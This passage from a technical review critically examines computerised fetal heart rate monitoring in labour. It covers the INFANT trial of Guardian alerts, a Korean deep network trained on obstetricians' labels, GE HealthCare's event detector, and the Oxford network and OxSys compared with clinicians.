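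| Any poor neonatal outcome | 172 (0.7%) | 171 (0.7%) | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Stillbirth during labour | 1 | 2 | 0.50 (0.05–5.53) |
| Death within 28 days | 6 | 4 | 1.51 (0.42–5.33) |
| Encephalopathy treated with cooling | 18 | 21 | 0.86 (0.46–1.61) |
| Neonatal unit admission after compromise at birth | 147 | 144 | 1.02 (0.81–1.29) |
| Cord pH below 7.05 | 268 (1.9%) | 278 (1.9%) | 0.95 (0.77–1.19) |
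| Cord pH below 7.05 with base deficit of 12 or more | 148 (1.1%) | 131 (1.0%) | 1.12 (0.82–1.52) |
| Apgar score below 4 at five minutes | 43 (0.2%) | 65 (0.3%) | 0.67 (0.40–1.11) |

The first five rows have 95% confidence intervals. The others have 99% intervals because the team set a stricter standard for its many secondary outcomes.

The number of poor outcomes was almost identical in the two groups. The confidence interval runs from an 18% fall to a 25% rise, so the trial rules out the halving that the team had planned to detect. However, the combined result mostly reflects admissions to a neonatal unit, which made up 291 of the 343 poor outcomes. With only 13 deaths and 39 babies who were cooled, the trial can't exclude a large benefit or a large harm for these rarer outcomes. When the team counted only the most clearly compromised of the admitted babies, 28 babies in the alert group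 and 29 in the control group had a poor outcome.

Cord blood pH is a more sensitive measure of the alerts' effect than death or encephalopathy, because acidaemia is much more common. Average pH was 7.24 in both groups, with the same spread. A pH below 7.15 occurred in 11.3% of babies with alerts and 11.8% without. If the alerts had led staff to deliver struggling babies earlier, these figures should have differed more between the groups. The pH results are less complete than the others, since 38% of babies had no recorded pH, but missing values were about equally common in the two groups.

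The Apgar result is the only one that noticeably favours the software. The difference, 43 against 65, would be narrowly significant at the usual 5% level, but not at the 1% level the team had chosen. With so many outcomes, one such result is likely to occur by chance, and cord pH, resuscitation and seizures showed no similar benefit.

The software did not reduce operative births either. Caesareans made up 24.4% of births with alerts and 23.8% without, and instrumental births made up 24.5% and 24.7%. Doctors tested blood from the baby's scalp slightly more often with alerts, in 10.3% of labours compared with 9.5% without. This was one of only two differences to pass the stricter test.

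At age two, the average development score was 98.0 in the alert group and 97.2 in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Four children in each group had cerebral palsy. These results are of limited value because only 56% of the parents contacted returned the questionnaire, and the comparison left out children with a poor outcome at birth, who were the most likely to have been injured in labour.

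An early count found 20 deaths in one group and 40 in the other, which surprised the researchers because the main results showed no difference. They kept following the children and then discovered that the English authority responsible for identifying deaths had been searching for fewer than half of the children. The complete count to age two was 29 deaths with alerts and 35 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

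As in INFANT, decision support made no clear difference to metabolic acidosis in the only other large trial, which enrolled 7,730 women and used a fetal electrocardiogram from a scalp electrode. Brocklehurst and colleagues also mention a Bulgarian trial with better results for acidosis, but it had only 220 women. At INFANT's acidosis rate of about 1%, two or three of their babies would be affected.

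### How often the alerts were right

Among women whose alerts staff could see, 97.5% had at least one, and a typical labour had nine.

| Alert | Women with at least one, alerts shown | Women with at least one, alerts hidden | Alerts per hour in women who had that colour (shown / hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 97.1% | 97.1% | 1.06 / 1.05 |
| Yellow | 74.5% | 74.1% | 0.35 / 0.40 |
| Red | 10.8% | 11.1% | 0.14 / 0.14 |

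Across both groups, 4,748 women had a red alert, and there were 343 poor outcomes. Brocklehurst and colleagues do not report how many of the poor outcomes followed a red alert, but the totals set an upper limit on the positive predictive value. Even if every one of them had, the share of red alerts followed by a poor outcome would have been

$$\frac{172+171}{2335+2413}=\frac{343}{4748}\approx 7\%$$

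At least 93% of women with a red alert had a baby without a poor outcome, and at most about 1% had a baby who died or was cooled. The software's specificity could still have been as high as 90%, because only a tenth of the about 43,000 women whose babies had no poor outcome had a red alert.

A yellow alert gave staff almost no information about the baby's likely outcome. Even if every poor outcome had followed a yellow alert, the risk after such an alert would have been 1.0%, compared with 0.7% for all babies in the trial.

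Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct alerts after which staff helped the baby in time. Philip Steer, an obstetrician and one of the investigators, examined the last red alert in 473 labours from across the hospitals to find out how often the software had read the trace correctly.

- In 276 (58%), the alert reflected a real concern about the baby's heart rate.
- In 128 (27%), the monitor had picked up the mother's heart rate instead of the baby's.
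- In 36 (8%), the software had misclassified accelerations.
- In 33 (7%), there was some other cause.

About two in five red alerts were therefore wrong about the trace itself. That figure doesn't include alerts that were right about the trace when the baby was not in danger. Most women who had a red alert had only one, so clinicians had no earlier one to compare it with. One person made all these judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but errors this common give staff good reason to check a red alert before acting on it.

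The proportion of women with red alerts also varied widely between hospitals, and Brocklehurst and colleagues do not explain why in their full report. At Warrington, 18% of women had a red alert, compared with 5.5% at Portsmouth, yet poor outcomes were somewhat less common at Warrington (0.5% of babies, compared with 0.8%). Each hospital had few poor outcomes and the women may have differed, but a hospital's red alert rate was clearly not a simple measure of how many of its babies were in trouble.

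### Whether staff behaved differently

Alerts in the control group were hidden, so staff there acted without the software's help. The median time from the last red alert to birth was still 58 minutes in both groups. Some alerts in both groups were false and needed no delivery, so false alerts alone cannot explain why the times matched. Either staff had usually noticed the problem already or the alert did not change their decision.

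There was more evidence that staff responded to yellow alerts. Women whose alerts were visible had 13% fewer yellow alerts per hour, and the rate was lower in 19 of the 21 hospitals or hospital groups analysed. Brocklehurst and colleagues suggest that staff may have reacted to a first yellow alert by reducing oxytocin or turning the mother on her side, which would have prevented further alerts, but they have no direct evidence of this. If so, these changes made traces look better without making babies healthier, which is possible because so few yellow alerts come before any harm.

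The software did not lead midwives to neglect women. Midwives made about 4.2 entries an hour on Guardian in both groups, which the researchers used as a rough sign that someone was in the room. In informal interviews at 11 sites, midwives generally reported no change in how they worked. Some said alarms in the second stage of labour distressed women, and that they might want to be able to switch the software off. Four women withdrew from the trial because they disliked the alerts.

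### The 71 babies with the worst outcomes

A panel with an obstetrician, a midwife and a neonatologist reviewed the care of every baby who died or had both a poor outcome and metabolic acidosis (a cord pH below 7.05 with a base deficit of at least 12). These 71 babies were about a fifth of those with a poor outcome. The panel did not know which babies had been in the alert group.

| Panel's judgement | With alerts (35 babies) | Without alerts (36 babies) |
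|---|---|---|
| No substandard care | 11 | 15 |
| Substandard care, but better care would not have changed the outcome | 7 | 2 |
| Better care might have changed the outcome | 3 | 6 |
| Better care would probably have changed the outcome | 14 | 13 |

Care was substandard in 45 of the 71 cases (63%), and better care would probably have led to a better outcome in 27 (38%). Visible alerts did not reduce either figure. The groups are small, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible. Hindsight bias may have affected the panel, which knew that each baby had a poor outcome.

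Comparable reviews of healthy births would help put the 63% in context. A Swedish study, *How often is a low Apgar score the result of substandard care*, found some substandard care in two-thirds of births with an Apgar score below 7 at five minutes and in one-third of the controls. Some of the failings in the INFANT cases probably occur in uneventful labours too.

Steer, Kovar and colleagues (2018), in *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes*, also rated the software's interpretation of these traces from 0 (completely invalid) to 10 (completely valid). It scored 10 in only 24 of the 71 cases (34%) and 6 or less in 28 (39%). The main faults were failures to recognise decelerations (15 cases), reduced variability (seven) and overly frequent contractions (five). A rule-based program must measure these basic features correctly, because even sensible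 rules about decelerations cannot work if the software misses them.

Together with the check on red alerts, this means the software both raised severe alerts when the monitor was tracking the mother's heart and misread the traces of many babies who were in trouble.

### Why the alerts did not help

Poor detection is the simplest explanation for the lack of benefit in INFANT, and there is direct evidence for it. The program had seemed to match experts on the developers' stored traces but performed much worse on the most important cases in 24 working hospitals, which shows how little the earlier studies had established. A more accurate program might have done better, so INFANT doesn't rule out a benefit from other kinds of software.

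*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* attributes the lack of a measured benefit to the trial's design instead. The same midwives and doctors looked after women in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and become better at reading traces without them. They may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Either would improve the control group's results and hide a benefit. Deaths were indeed rarer than forecast, at 0.3 per 1,000 births rather than about one, but the forecast came from other populations and could have been too high.

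Brocklehurst and colleagues had foreseen this problem. They argued, but did not test, that some clinicians are naturally poor at recognising patterns and would not learn from the alerts, so the software should still have helped them. The differences in yellow alerts and scalp blood tests are better evidence, because they show that staff still treated the two groups differently. Learning could have hidden a small benefit, but is unlikely to have hidden a large one. Assigning whole hospitals to use the software or not would have settled the question. The team considered this but decided it was not feasible, because too few hospitals had Guardian and poor outcomes were too rare.

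The hospitals in INFANT added alerts to their usual care without extra training and without agreeing on what staff should do when an alert appeared. In the earlier study of low Apgar scores, substandard care fell sharply after trace training, although a before-and-after comparison can't prove that the training was the cause. INFANT tested alerts alone, so it doesn't show whether alerts combined with a clear plan of action would work better.

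Brocklehurst and colleagues judge that most of the preventable harm came from poor decisions after staff had recognised that the trace was abnormal. They conclude that their first hypothesis was wrong and that failure to recognise abnormal traces is not the main problem. Steer and colleagues also conclude that better recognition is not enough to reduce substandard care.

The randomised comparison supports this only in part. A trial can show that better recognition does not improve care only if it improves recognition, and software that read only a third of the worst cases correctly may not have done so. The case notes are stronger evidence, because a panel can see from them that a doctor noted an abnormal trace and then waited, whatever the software displayed. But the notes came from a few dozen labours, and the panel judged them with hindsight. The Swedish study found that staff misread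 traces, but also that they responded too slowly to abnormal ones and used oxytocin incautiously.

A more accurate program could reduce the first kind of failure. It would do little about the second unless it also changed what staff did next, for example by prompting them to stop oxytocin or call a senior doctor. The possible gain is also limited, because better care might have helped, or probably would have helped, 36 of the 71 babies, about one in 1,300 births in the trial. The true figure may be higher, because a surviving baby with no cord pH could not qualify for review. Even so, a program would need to pick out a few labours from thousands, with few enough false alarms that staff still responded to its alerts.

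## A Korean network trained to match obstetricians' readings

INFANT's rule-based software missed decelerations or low variability in the traces of some babies in trouble. A deep network can learn to recognise these patterns from examples labelled by clinicians. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study*, tried this with 22,522 deliveries at 14 South Korean hospitals, keeping three of the hospitals for testing. Their network classifies each five-minute segment of trace as normal or abnormal. They compared its classifications with obstetricians' readings of the same segments, so the results measure its agreement with doctors rather than its accuracy in finding babies short of oxygen.

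### From images to labelled segments

The team collected the traces, from 2010 to 2020, as image files and first had to convert them to numbers. They used the Hough transform, a standard method for finding lines and curves in an image, to read the heart rate and contractions once every two seconds. The original signal has four values a second, so five minutes of trace yielded 150 heart rate values instead of 1,200. Park and colleagues think the lost detail may have reduced the network's performance. They kept odd-looking values in case these were meaningful, but excluded data with gaps of more than a minute, so the results don't cover longer signal loss.

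They then cut the recordings into about 104,000 five-minute segments. Each delivery contributed only 23 minutes on average, because obstetricians had to label every segment and the team wanted to include as many women as possible. Two obstetricians from each hospital independently labelled that hospital's segments. When they disagreed, a senior colleague with more than 15 years' experience decided. Each segment therefore has a single label, even if its correct reading remains doubtful, and the paper does not report how often the first two readers disagreed.

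A segment counted as abnormal if it contained late decelerations, variable decelerations, absent variability or a sinusoidal pattern. Park and colleagues describe these as patterns that require obstetric intervention and cite the FIGO guideline, but FIGO is less strict about both late and variable decelerations. A five-minute segment is also too short to show a half-hour pattern or a ten-minute baseline. The definition leaves out a fast or slow baseline, for which ordinary monitors already sound an alarm, and prolonged decelerations, even though the researchers later name these decelerations among the network's targets. Calling a segment abnormal means that it contains one of the listed patterns, which is a much weaker claim than that the baby is in danger.

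By this definition, 15.9% of the recorded time at the 11 development hospitals was abnormal, and 17.4% at the three held-out hospitals. These maternity populations were unusual. Park and colleagues report that about 40% of babies in the development data were premature, and their figures imply that about 62% were born by caesarean, compared with 24% in INFANT. Some deliveries were elective, so some of the data probably comes from women who were not in labour.

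### How the network works

The team tried several designs and chose SE-ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. Networks this deep are hard to train if every layer has to pass on all the useful information from the one before. A residual network avoids the problem by adding each block's input back to its output:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the block and $F$ is the operation its filters perform. The block only has to learn a correction to $x$, and if no correction helps, $F$ can shrink to zero.

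"SE" stands for squeeze-and-excitation, a way of adjusting how much each filter counts. Each filter's row of outputs is called a channel. The network averages each channel over the whole segment, feeds the averages into a small additional network, and gets back a weight between 0 and 1 for every channel:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_{c,t}, \qquad s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big), \qquad \tilde{u}_{c,t} = s_c\,u_{c,t}$$

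Here $u_{c,t}$ is the output of channel $c$ at time $t$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For example, if a segment contains many steep falls, the network can strengthen the channels that help to classify them and weaken the others.

SE-ResNet50 has 28 million parameters, which is a lot to fit with about 100,000 segments, and convolutional filters detect local shapes better than they summarise a whole signal. The team therefore also gave the network seven statistics: the maximum, minimum, mean, median, variance, standard deviation and number of peaks. They kept a statistic only if it raised the AUC by at least 0.001 on data set aside for tuning. They split the development data by delivery, using 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, so segments from one labour could not appear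 in both the training and the test data.

### How closely it matched the obstetricians

| Test data | Deliveries | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development hospitals | about 1,870 | 0.880 | 0.625 |
| Largest held-out hospital | 2,372 | 0.862 | 0.553 |
| Middle held-out hospital | 1,307 | 0.895 | 0.615 |
| Smallest held-out hospital | 191 | 0.862 | 0.601 |

The network did about as well at the held-out hospitals as at the development hospitals. Each hospital's own obstetricians had labelled its traces, so the network agreed with doctors whose labels it had never trained on and had learned more than the habits of one team. This is encouraging, but all 14 hospitals belonged to one national project and used the same labelling scheme and conversion from images, so a hospital abroad with different monitors would be a harder test.

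The last column, the area under the precision-recall curve, is less impressive. Precision is the same as positive predictive value (PPV), and recall is the same as sensitivity. The curve shows how precision changes as the operating point moves to catch more of the abnormal segments, and the area under it is roughly the average precision. Random scores would give an area equal to the base rate, about 0.16 here, so 0.625 is nearly four times what guessing would achieve. It also means that a large share of flags are wrong at many operating points. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it compares one abnormal segment with one normal segment, whereas the recordings contain five normal segments for every abnormal one.

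Performance varied little between groups of women. Across the four test sets, the AUC ranged from 0.839 to 0.907 for preterm and term babies, emergency and elective deliveries, and single and multiple pregnancies. The lowest value was for elective deliveries at the largest held-out hospital. The AUC was lower for multiple than single pregnancies at the middle-sized hospital (0.860 against 0.907) but slightly higher at the largest (0.861 against 0.853). The smallest hospital had too few deliveries for differences between groups to mean much.

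The network was also reasonably well calibrated, although at the smallest hospital it overestimated the probability of abnormality when its scores were high. The team had not added extra abnormal segments to the training data, which probably helped. A score of 30% means that obstetricians would call about 30% of such segments abnormal, so a midwife who read it as a 30% risk of acidaemia would be badly misled.

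### How many flags an hour

Park and colleagues set the operating point with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. They chose the score that made J largest in the development data. On the internal test, this gave a specificity of 0.810 and a negative predictive value (NPV) of 0.947. Their table comparing the network with earlier systems has the same two figures but no sensitivity or PPV, which a ward would need to know. It is possible to estimate both by rearranging the NPV formula and using 15.9% as the base rate:

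$$Se = 1-\frac{Sp\,(1-p)}{p}\left(\frac{1}{NPV}-1\right) = 1-\frac{0.810\times 0.841}{0.159}\left(\frac{1}{0.947}-1\right)\approx 0.76$$

$$PPV = \frac{0.76\times 0.159}{0.76\times 0.159+0.19\times 0.841}\approx 0.43$$

The network caught about 76% of abnormal segments (its sensitivity), and about 43% of its flags were right (its positive predictive value, or PPV). The team did not report these percentages, which are calculated from the published figures. They assume that the internal test set had the same share of abnormal segments as the full development data, which is likely because the team split the deliveries at random. If the share were 14%, sensitivity would be 72% and PPV 38%. If it were 18%, they would be 79% and 48%. The sensitivity estimate also fits the AUC of 0.88, since a model with that AUC and bell-shaped score distributions would have a sensitivity of about 78% at this specificity.

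An hour of monitoring contains twelve segments, of which 1.9 would be abnormal on average. The network would flag about 1.5 of these and miss 0.5, and would also flag 1.9 of the 10.1 normal segments. Over an eight-hour labour, that comes to about 15 false flags, 12 correct flags and four missed abnormal segments. By comparison, a typical labour in INFANT had nine alerts of any colour.

Among lower-risk women, if only 5% of segments were abnormal, there would still be about 2.2 false flags an hour but only one correct flag every two hours, and PPV would fall to 17%. There might be fewer separate alarms than flags, because a doubtful pattern that lasts 20 minutes could cause four flags in a row, which a ward system could merge. However, a flag counts as "correct" here if the obstetricians also called the segment abnormal. Most babies with such segments are probably born in good condition, so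 the share of flags that point to a baby in trouble would be far below 43%.

Park and colleagues write that the high NPVs, 90.1% to 94.6% at the held-out hospitals, reflect a strong ability to rule out false positives. This is a mistake, because the errors included in NPV are false negatives. An NPV of 94.7% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anything would have an NPV of 84.1% on these data. At the held-out hospital with the lowest NPV, about one in ten unflagged segments was abnormal.

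### Finding individual decelerations

Software can mark each acceleration, deceleration and contraction instead of giving a verdict on five minutes of trace, so that clinicians can see what it has found. *Development of a novel artificial intelligence algorithm for interpreting fetal heart rate* (Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues, 2025) describes an event detector of this kind from GE HealthCare, which makes fetal monitors and funded the work. The detector uses three small networks in parallel, one for each type of event, and all three receive both the heart rate and the contraction signal. Ordinary rules then determine the type of each deceleration and the NICHD category from the detected events.

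Experienced labour-ward nurses labelled ten-minute traces from 19 American birthing centres. Two other nurses then independently accepted or rejected each set of labels. Of 4,200 traces, both reviewers accepted the labels for 591, one accepted them for 2,421, and neither did for 1,188. The team used only the 591 for the final test, which gives a reliable standard but limits the test to the clearest 14% of traces.

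The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times \text{precision}\times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A detector that found every event but was correct in only 10% of its detections would have an F1 of 0.18, although the simple average of the two figures is 0.55. F1 does not include true negatives, which suits event detection because there is no natural way to count decelerations that did not happen.

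| Event | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerations | 0.736 | 0.883 | 0.803 |
| Decelerations | 0.460 | 0.598 | 0.520 |
| Contractions | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.868 |

The detector missed 54% of decelerations, and 40% of those it reported were not in the nurses' labels, even though any overlap with a labelled event counted as a hit. Its baseline was within 5 beats per minute of the nurses' in 91.5% of traces. Pardasani and colleagues call the overall performance promising and refer to high sensitivity, but sensitivity wasn't high for decelerations, the most important events for spotting oxygen shortage. As with INFANT's software, the rules applied afterwards can't make up for a deceleration the detector missed.

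Some smaller studies report much better figures for decelerations, largely because they set an easier task. Huang, Yu and Shan (2024), in *A multimodal deep learning-based algorithm for specific fetal heart rate events detection*, report 94.4% accuracy for decelerations in the public Czech recordings. But they had first cut the decelerations out of the traces and mixed them with an equal number of event-free segments, so the network did not have to search a continuous recording. Accuracy fell to 67.0% when the network had to sort decelerations into early, late, variable and prolonged.

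Sato, Hirono and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison and verification of detection accuracy for late deceleration*, also used the Czech recordings, with 86 examples of late decelerations. Their network had an AUC of 0.928 but an F1 of only 0.711, another case of a high AUC despite many errors. The task was again simplified, because the team centred three-minute windows on late decelerations that obstetricians had already identified and took the comparison windows from random points in other labours.

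### The GE detector against nurses

In *Evaluating AI approaches for fetal heart rate interpretation*, GE HealthCare reports that its algorithm stayed within a preset margin of clinicians' performance on four of five main measures. This is the same system as the event detector. *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm* (Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the test, cites the 2025 paper as the source of the algorithm and gives the same number of training traces. GE HealthCare describes the algorithm as research and not a product.

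The team used 800 half-hour traces from five American hospitals. The algorithm and one of ten nurses read each trace, and a panel of three specially certified nurses accepted one reading, both or neither, without knowing which was the algorithm's. The algorithm passed a measure if the panel's acceptance rate for its readings was less than 15 percentage points below the rate for the ten nurses' readings, even at the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference.

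| Measure | Nurses' readings accepted | Algorithm's readings accepted | Difference in percentage points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.3% | 65.9% | 3.4 (−1.5 to 8.3) |
| Accelerations | 92.9% | 89.9% | 3.0 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Decelerations | 80.6% | 73.5% | 7.1 (3.7 to 10.6) |
| Contraction frequency | 43.0% | 34.8% | 8.3 (3.6 to 12.9) |
| Contraction duration | 44.0% | 21.9% | 22.1 (17.4 to 26.9) |
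| Variability | 91.4% | 93.1% | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.6) |
| Type of deceleration | 74.0% | 64.9% | 9.1 (5.4 to 12.9) |

An algorithm can pass this test and still do worse than the nurses. The nurses did better on accelerations, decelerations, deceleration type and contraction frequency, since the confidence interval for each excludes zero. The algorithm failed the test on contraction duration. It still failed when the team allowed 20 seconds' leeway, because the interval then reached 17.6 points. An earlier conference abstract by Pardasani, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Oral Concurrent Session 5*, had called the results comparable for all measures, including contraction duration.

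The algorithm trailed the nurses most in detecting decelerations, where accuracy matters most. It detected them in 74.3% of the traces that had them, compared with 90.8% for the nurses. The published rates imply that 152 traces had decelerations, of which the algorithm missed 39 and the nurses 14. Of the 632 traces without decelerations, the algorithm wrongly reported some in 169 and the nurses in 138. The algorithm's sensitivity was higher than the 46% recall in the earlier test, but this task was easier because finding any one deceleration in half an hour was enough. Pardasani and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm was less sensitive than the nurses and that a 15-point margin may hide clinically important differences.

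The panel rejected more than half of the nurses' readings of how often contractions came, although all the nurses had at least five years' experience.

### The case for and against expert labels

Huang and colleagues argue that expert labels are more reliable than labels from cord blood for training a network. Cord pH gives one label for a whole labour, even if the baby was short of oxygen for only part of it, and prompt treatment can return the pH to normal. An expert's label applies to a particular stretch of trace. Park and colleagues add that obstetricians work by recognising patterns as they appear and rarely use predictions of acidaemia.

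Clinicians can also check software that copies their readings. If it flags a late deceleration, a midwife can look at the trace and agree or disagree at once, whereas nobody can check a predicted pH directly until there is blood to test. This advantage depends on how specific the output is. GE's detector marks the deceleration itself, but the Korean network only labels five minutes of trace as abnormal, without identifying which of the four patterns it found. Park and colleagues list the network as not interpretable.

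The main objection is that a network trained on expert labels also learns the experts' mistakes, and experts often disagree. Pardasani and colleagues found that large networks tended to overfit, which they attribute to clinicians disagreeing about what counts as an event. Consistent labels are easier to learn, whether or not they are correct. Sato and colleagues cite a study in which a network learned to detect late decelerations better from a fuzzy-logic program's labels than from obstetricians' labels. With the obstetricians' labels, its AUC was below 0.60.

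A network trained on many doctors' readings may be more consistent than any one doctor, because training can average out individual mistakes. It can't correct errors that most doctors share, and it adds new errors when it copies their readings imperfectly. Suppose that readers detect 51% of acidaemic babies and flag 7% of the others, as FIGO's pathological category did in Skåne. If software copies those readings with a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 81%, and its copying errors are unrelated to the baby's condition, it will flag 48% of acidaemic babies and 23% of the others, which is slightly worse detection with about three times as many false alarms. Training on doctors' readings also wouldn't reveal useful signs that guidelines leave out, such as the time the heart rate spends below its baseline.

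One study seems to contradict this. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Objective interpretation of intrapartum cardiotocography images using attention-guided convolutional neural networks*, trained a network on 1,622 traces from one Chinese hospital, where obstetricians had applied the FIGO categories. It matched their readings with a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 93.7%. Zhou and colleagues also report 95.65% accuracy at identifying a cord pH below 7.05 in the Czech recordings, which is 3.65 percentage points better than calling every baby healthy. Even that gain is hard to explain if the network was simply reproducing FIGO readings, because it had learned to flag suspicious traces as well as pathological ones, and in Skåne that rule flagged 64% of babies without acidaemia.

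The Korean data could help show how well expert labels reflect the baby's condition. Babies with abnormal traces at the development hospitals were more likely to need a breathing tube (10.5% compared with 5.9%), but their average Apgar score at five minutes was almost the same (8.7 compared with 8.9). Park and colleagues had these outcomes but tested the network only against the labels. Comparing the network's flags with the outcomes would show whether it identifies babies who need help at least as well as the obstetricians who labelled the traces.

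## Missed injuries and late warnings in the Oxford and Mount Sinai studies

The Korean network learned from obstetricians' readings. Researchers can instead train a network on the baby's condition at birth, so that it can learn any pattern that precedes a bad outcome, even one that no guideline mentions. *Multimodal Convolutional Neural Networks to Detect Fetal Compromise During Labor and Delivery* (Petrozziello, Redman and colleagues, 2019) describes the first large attempt, which used 35,429 births at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford between 1993 and 2011. Researchers have since moved on to other designs, but two weaknesses of the Oxford network still matter. It did poorly on injured babies whose cord blood was not acidic, and it scored each trace at a point when it may be too late to act.

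### How the Oxford network learned

The network has two convolutional branches of 12 layers each, one for the heart rate and one for the contractions. Each takes the last hour of its signal as 900 values, one every four seconds. The network also takes ten quality scores, each giving the share of valid heart rate readings in a 15-minute stretch. It multiplies the output of the heart rate branch by these scores, then combines the two branches into one probability that the baby is compromised. It worked mostly from the heart rate, because the contraction signal was good enough to use in only 24% of births. The team replaced the rest with zeros, so for about three-quarters of the babies the input didn't show how decelerations lined up with contractions.

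Only about 4% of the babies were affected, so a network that called every baby healthy would be right 96% of the time. To prevent this, Petrozziello and colleagues made each mistake on an affected baby count as much as 24 mistakes on healthy ones. Training then minimises a weighted error:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,24\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if baby $i$ was affected and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is the network's score, between 0 and 1. A healthy baby with a score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, while an affected baby with a score of 0.1 adds 55. The team also tried discarding some of the healthy births or resampling the data, but these methods worked less well on new births.

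The weighting has a side effect. For babies with a true risk $r$, the score that minimises the error is not $r$ but

$$p = \frac{24r}{24r + (1-r)}$$

A baby at the average risk of 4% would get a score of about 50%, and a baby with a risk of 20% would get 86%. Someone would have to convert these scores before a midwife could read them as risks.

### OxSys 1.5 and the main test

The Oxford group already had a simpler program, OxSys 1.5, which Georgieva, Redman and Papageorghiou described in 2017 in *Computerized data-driven interpretation of the intrapartum cardiotocogram*. It relies mainly on decelerative capacity, the average size of the downward movements in the heart rate. Deep, steep or frequent decelerations increase it. The program measures it over 15 minutes, updates the result every five minutes and raises an alarm if it reaches 6.8 beats per minute. The normal range is about 2 to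 4. If the waters contain thick meconium or the mother has pre-eclampsia (a pregnancy disorder with high blood pressure), the threshold falls to 4. The program also raises an alarm if the heart rate is flat and has no accelerations in the first hour.

The table compares OxSys with clinicians on 22,790 births. "Severe" means death, encephalopathy, or at least 48 hours in intensive care after intubation or cardiac massage, whatever the pH.

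| Baby's condition | Babies | Clinicians operated for fetal distress | OxSys 1.5 raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 187 | 71 (38.0%) | 81 (43.3%) |
| pH below 7.05, not severe | 613 | 190 (31.0%) | 221 (36.1%) |
| pH 7.05 to below 7.15, not severe | 3,197 | 719 (22.5%) | 789 (24.7%) |
| pH 7.15 or above, not severe | 18,793 | 3,068 (16.3%) | 2,710 (14.4%) |

OxSys did slightly better in every row, but it still missed 498 of the 800 babies in the top two rows. Only 8% of the babies it flagged were in those two groups, compared with 6% for the clinicians. Georgieva and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same births they used for testing, as was done with the new Skåne template.

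The deep network had a fairer test, because the team set aside 15% of the births at random before training. The main test set of 4,429 births included 180 acidaemic babies, with a cord pH below 7.05, and 4,249 healthy babies, with a pH of 7.15 or above. At a threshold that flagged 15% of the healthy babies, the network detected 53% of the acidaemic babies, compared with 31% for clinical practice. It missed about 85 of the 180, whereas clinicians missed about 124. The network also outperformed OxSys 1.5, and it did better than earlier programs on smaller sets of recordings from Lyon and Brno.

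This was an improvement, but the network also flagged about 640 healthy babies, so only 13% of its alerts in this test were correct. Its AUC was 0.76, the same as Cahill and colleagues reported for a single hand-measured feature, total deceleration area. Their cohort was different and they used a pH cut-off of 7.10, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the network detected much that a simple measure of decelerations would miss.

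The comparison with OxSys also favours the network because the two were tested differently. OxSys checks the trace every five minutes throughout labour, and a single false alarm at any time counts against it. The network gave one score per baby, based on the final hour. On a ward, nobody knows which hour will be the last, so the network would have to score the trace repeatedly. Each new score could flag a healthy baby, so the share of healthy babies with at least one false alarm would rise above 15% unless the hospital chose a stricter operating point.

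### Whether the comparison with clinicians was fair

In both Oxford studies, the researchers inferred how well clinicians detected compromised babies from hospital records, rather than asking them to read traces. After a caesarean or instrumental birth, the clinician in charge had picked the main reason from a list of eight, such as fetal distress, failure to progress or a prolonged second stage. The researchers counted an operation for fetal distress as a correct detection if the baby was compromised and as a false alarm if the baby was healthy. They counted every other compromised baby as missed.

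This method counts a worrying trace as noticed only if clinicians operated and gave the trace as the main reason. It therefore counts a miss if a midwife recognised a worrying trace but the baby was born minutes later without an operation, or if a doctor was worried about the trace but gave slow progress as the main reason for a caesarean. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because clinicians chose the reason after the birth, when they could already see whether the baby was unwell.

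A more serious problem is that a baby rescued in time counts as a false alarm, which Georgieva and colleagues call the treatment paradox. Suppose 100 babies would become acidaemic without help, and doctors recognise 50 of them but deliver only 25 in time. Doctors will have operated, too late, on 25 of the 75 babies born acidaemic, so their measured sensitivity will be 33% even though they recognised half of the babies in danger. A program that flagged a random half of the original 100 would score about 50%, because its alerts would not have changed who became acidaemic.

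It is possible to estimate how much rescue would be needed to close the gap in the main test. If clinicians had prevented acidaemia in $R$ babies, their true sensitivity would be

$$\frac{56+R}{180+R}$$

This equals the network's 53% when $R$ is about 84. At the 16.3% rate in the OxSys study, clinicians would have operated for fetal distress in about 690 of the 4,249 healthy births, so they would have matched the network if roughly one in eight of these operations had prevented acidaemia. The calculation assumes that the network would also have flagged 53% of the rescued babies. It would probably have flagged more, because these babies had worrying traces, and clinicians would then need a higher rescue rate to match it.

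Georgieva and colleagues reduce the problem by excluding babies with a pH between 7.05 and 7.15 from the healthy group, since delivery may have partly rescued some of them. But a very prompt delivery can leave the pH above 7.15, and past records cannot show what would have happened without the operation. The 53% and 31% are therefore good evidence that the network finds many acidaemic babies whom doctors did not deliver for fetal distress, but weaker evidence that it reads traces better than doctors do.

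### The babies outside the main test

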